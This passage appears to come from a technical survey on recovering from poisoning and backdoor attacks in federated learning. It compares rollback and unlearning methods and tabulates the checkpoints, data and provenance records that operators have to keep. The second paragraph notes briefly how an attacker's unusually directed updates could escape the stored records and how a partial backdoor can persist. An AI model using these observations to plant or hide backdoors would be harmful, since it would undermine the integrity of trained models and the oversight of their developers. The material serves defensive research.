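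*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reduces storage by keeping updates from 70% of the participants in 60% of the rounds, which is 42% of the full record. The server rolls back to the latest stored model on which the malicious participants have had limited influence, rather than to the initial model. In training runs of 40 rounds, that model came from round 5 to 7 when few participants were malicious and from round 2 or 3 when half were. Each recovery round took about half as long as a round of full retraining on MNIST, but only 4% less time on CIFAR-10.

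Both ways of saving are risky with backdoors. A model with limited malicious influence can have a low ASR and still contain part of a backdoor, which new poison could build on. The server keeps the updates most similar in direction to the combined update, so an attacker whose update points in an unusual direction may leave no record, unless they scale it up enough to dominate the average. Jiang and colleagues treat a missing record as a sign that the participant had little effect, but a backdoor may need only a small change to the weights.

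Two newer methods also start from a list of known attackers. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) aims to remove the attackers' contributions without retraining from scratch. In *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026), the server estimates the updates itself after an initial phase and checks them for abnormalities. Attackers missing from the list can poison any round in which they still compute real updates.

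### Records an operator has to keep

| Measure | Checkpoints | Data | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update audit | The one before each audited step | Exact batches, their order, and random seeds | Who computed the step |
| Selection penalty | None | None | Lasting identities and past catches |
| Higher learning rate | One to return to if accuracy drops | None | None |
| Waiting period | None | Evidence that the waiting data are clean | Where the waiting data came from |
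| Tracing | Several from the suspect period | Training examples, or participants' updates | Source of each example or update |
| Rollback | One from before the attack | All later data, sorted by update | Source of each example |

An audit needs more exact records than a rollback. The auditor has to reproduce a training step almost perfectly, so a mistake in the recorded order of the data could make an honest trainer look dishonest. A developer who rolls back only needs a good model without the poison, and can usually replay the data in a different order. Recording the order takes little storage, since a random seed and a list of example IDs are enough.

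Storing the data and their sources is harder, especially if users can ask the developer to delete what they contributed. The developer also has to keep these records for longer than it takes to discover a backdoor. A developer who scans every three months but deletes training data after 30 days might find a backdoor, use old checkpoints to work out when it appeared, and then have too little data left to replay.
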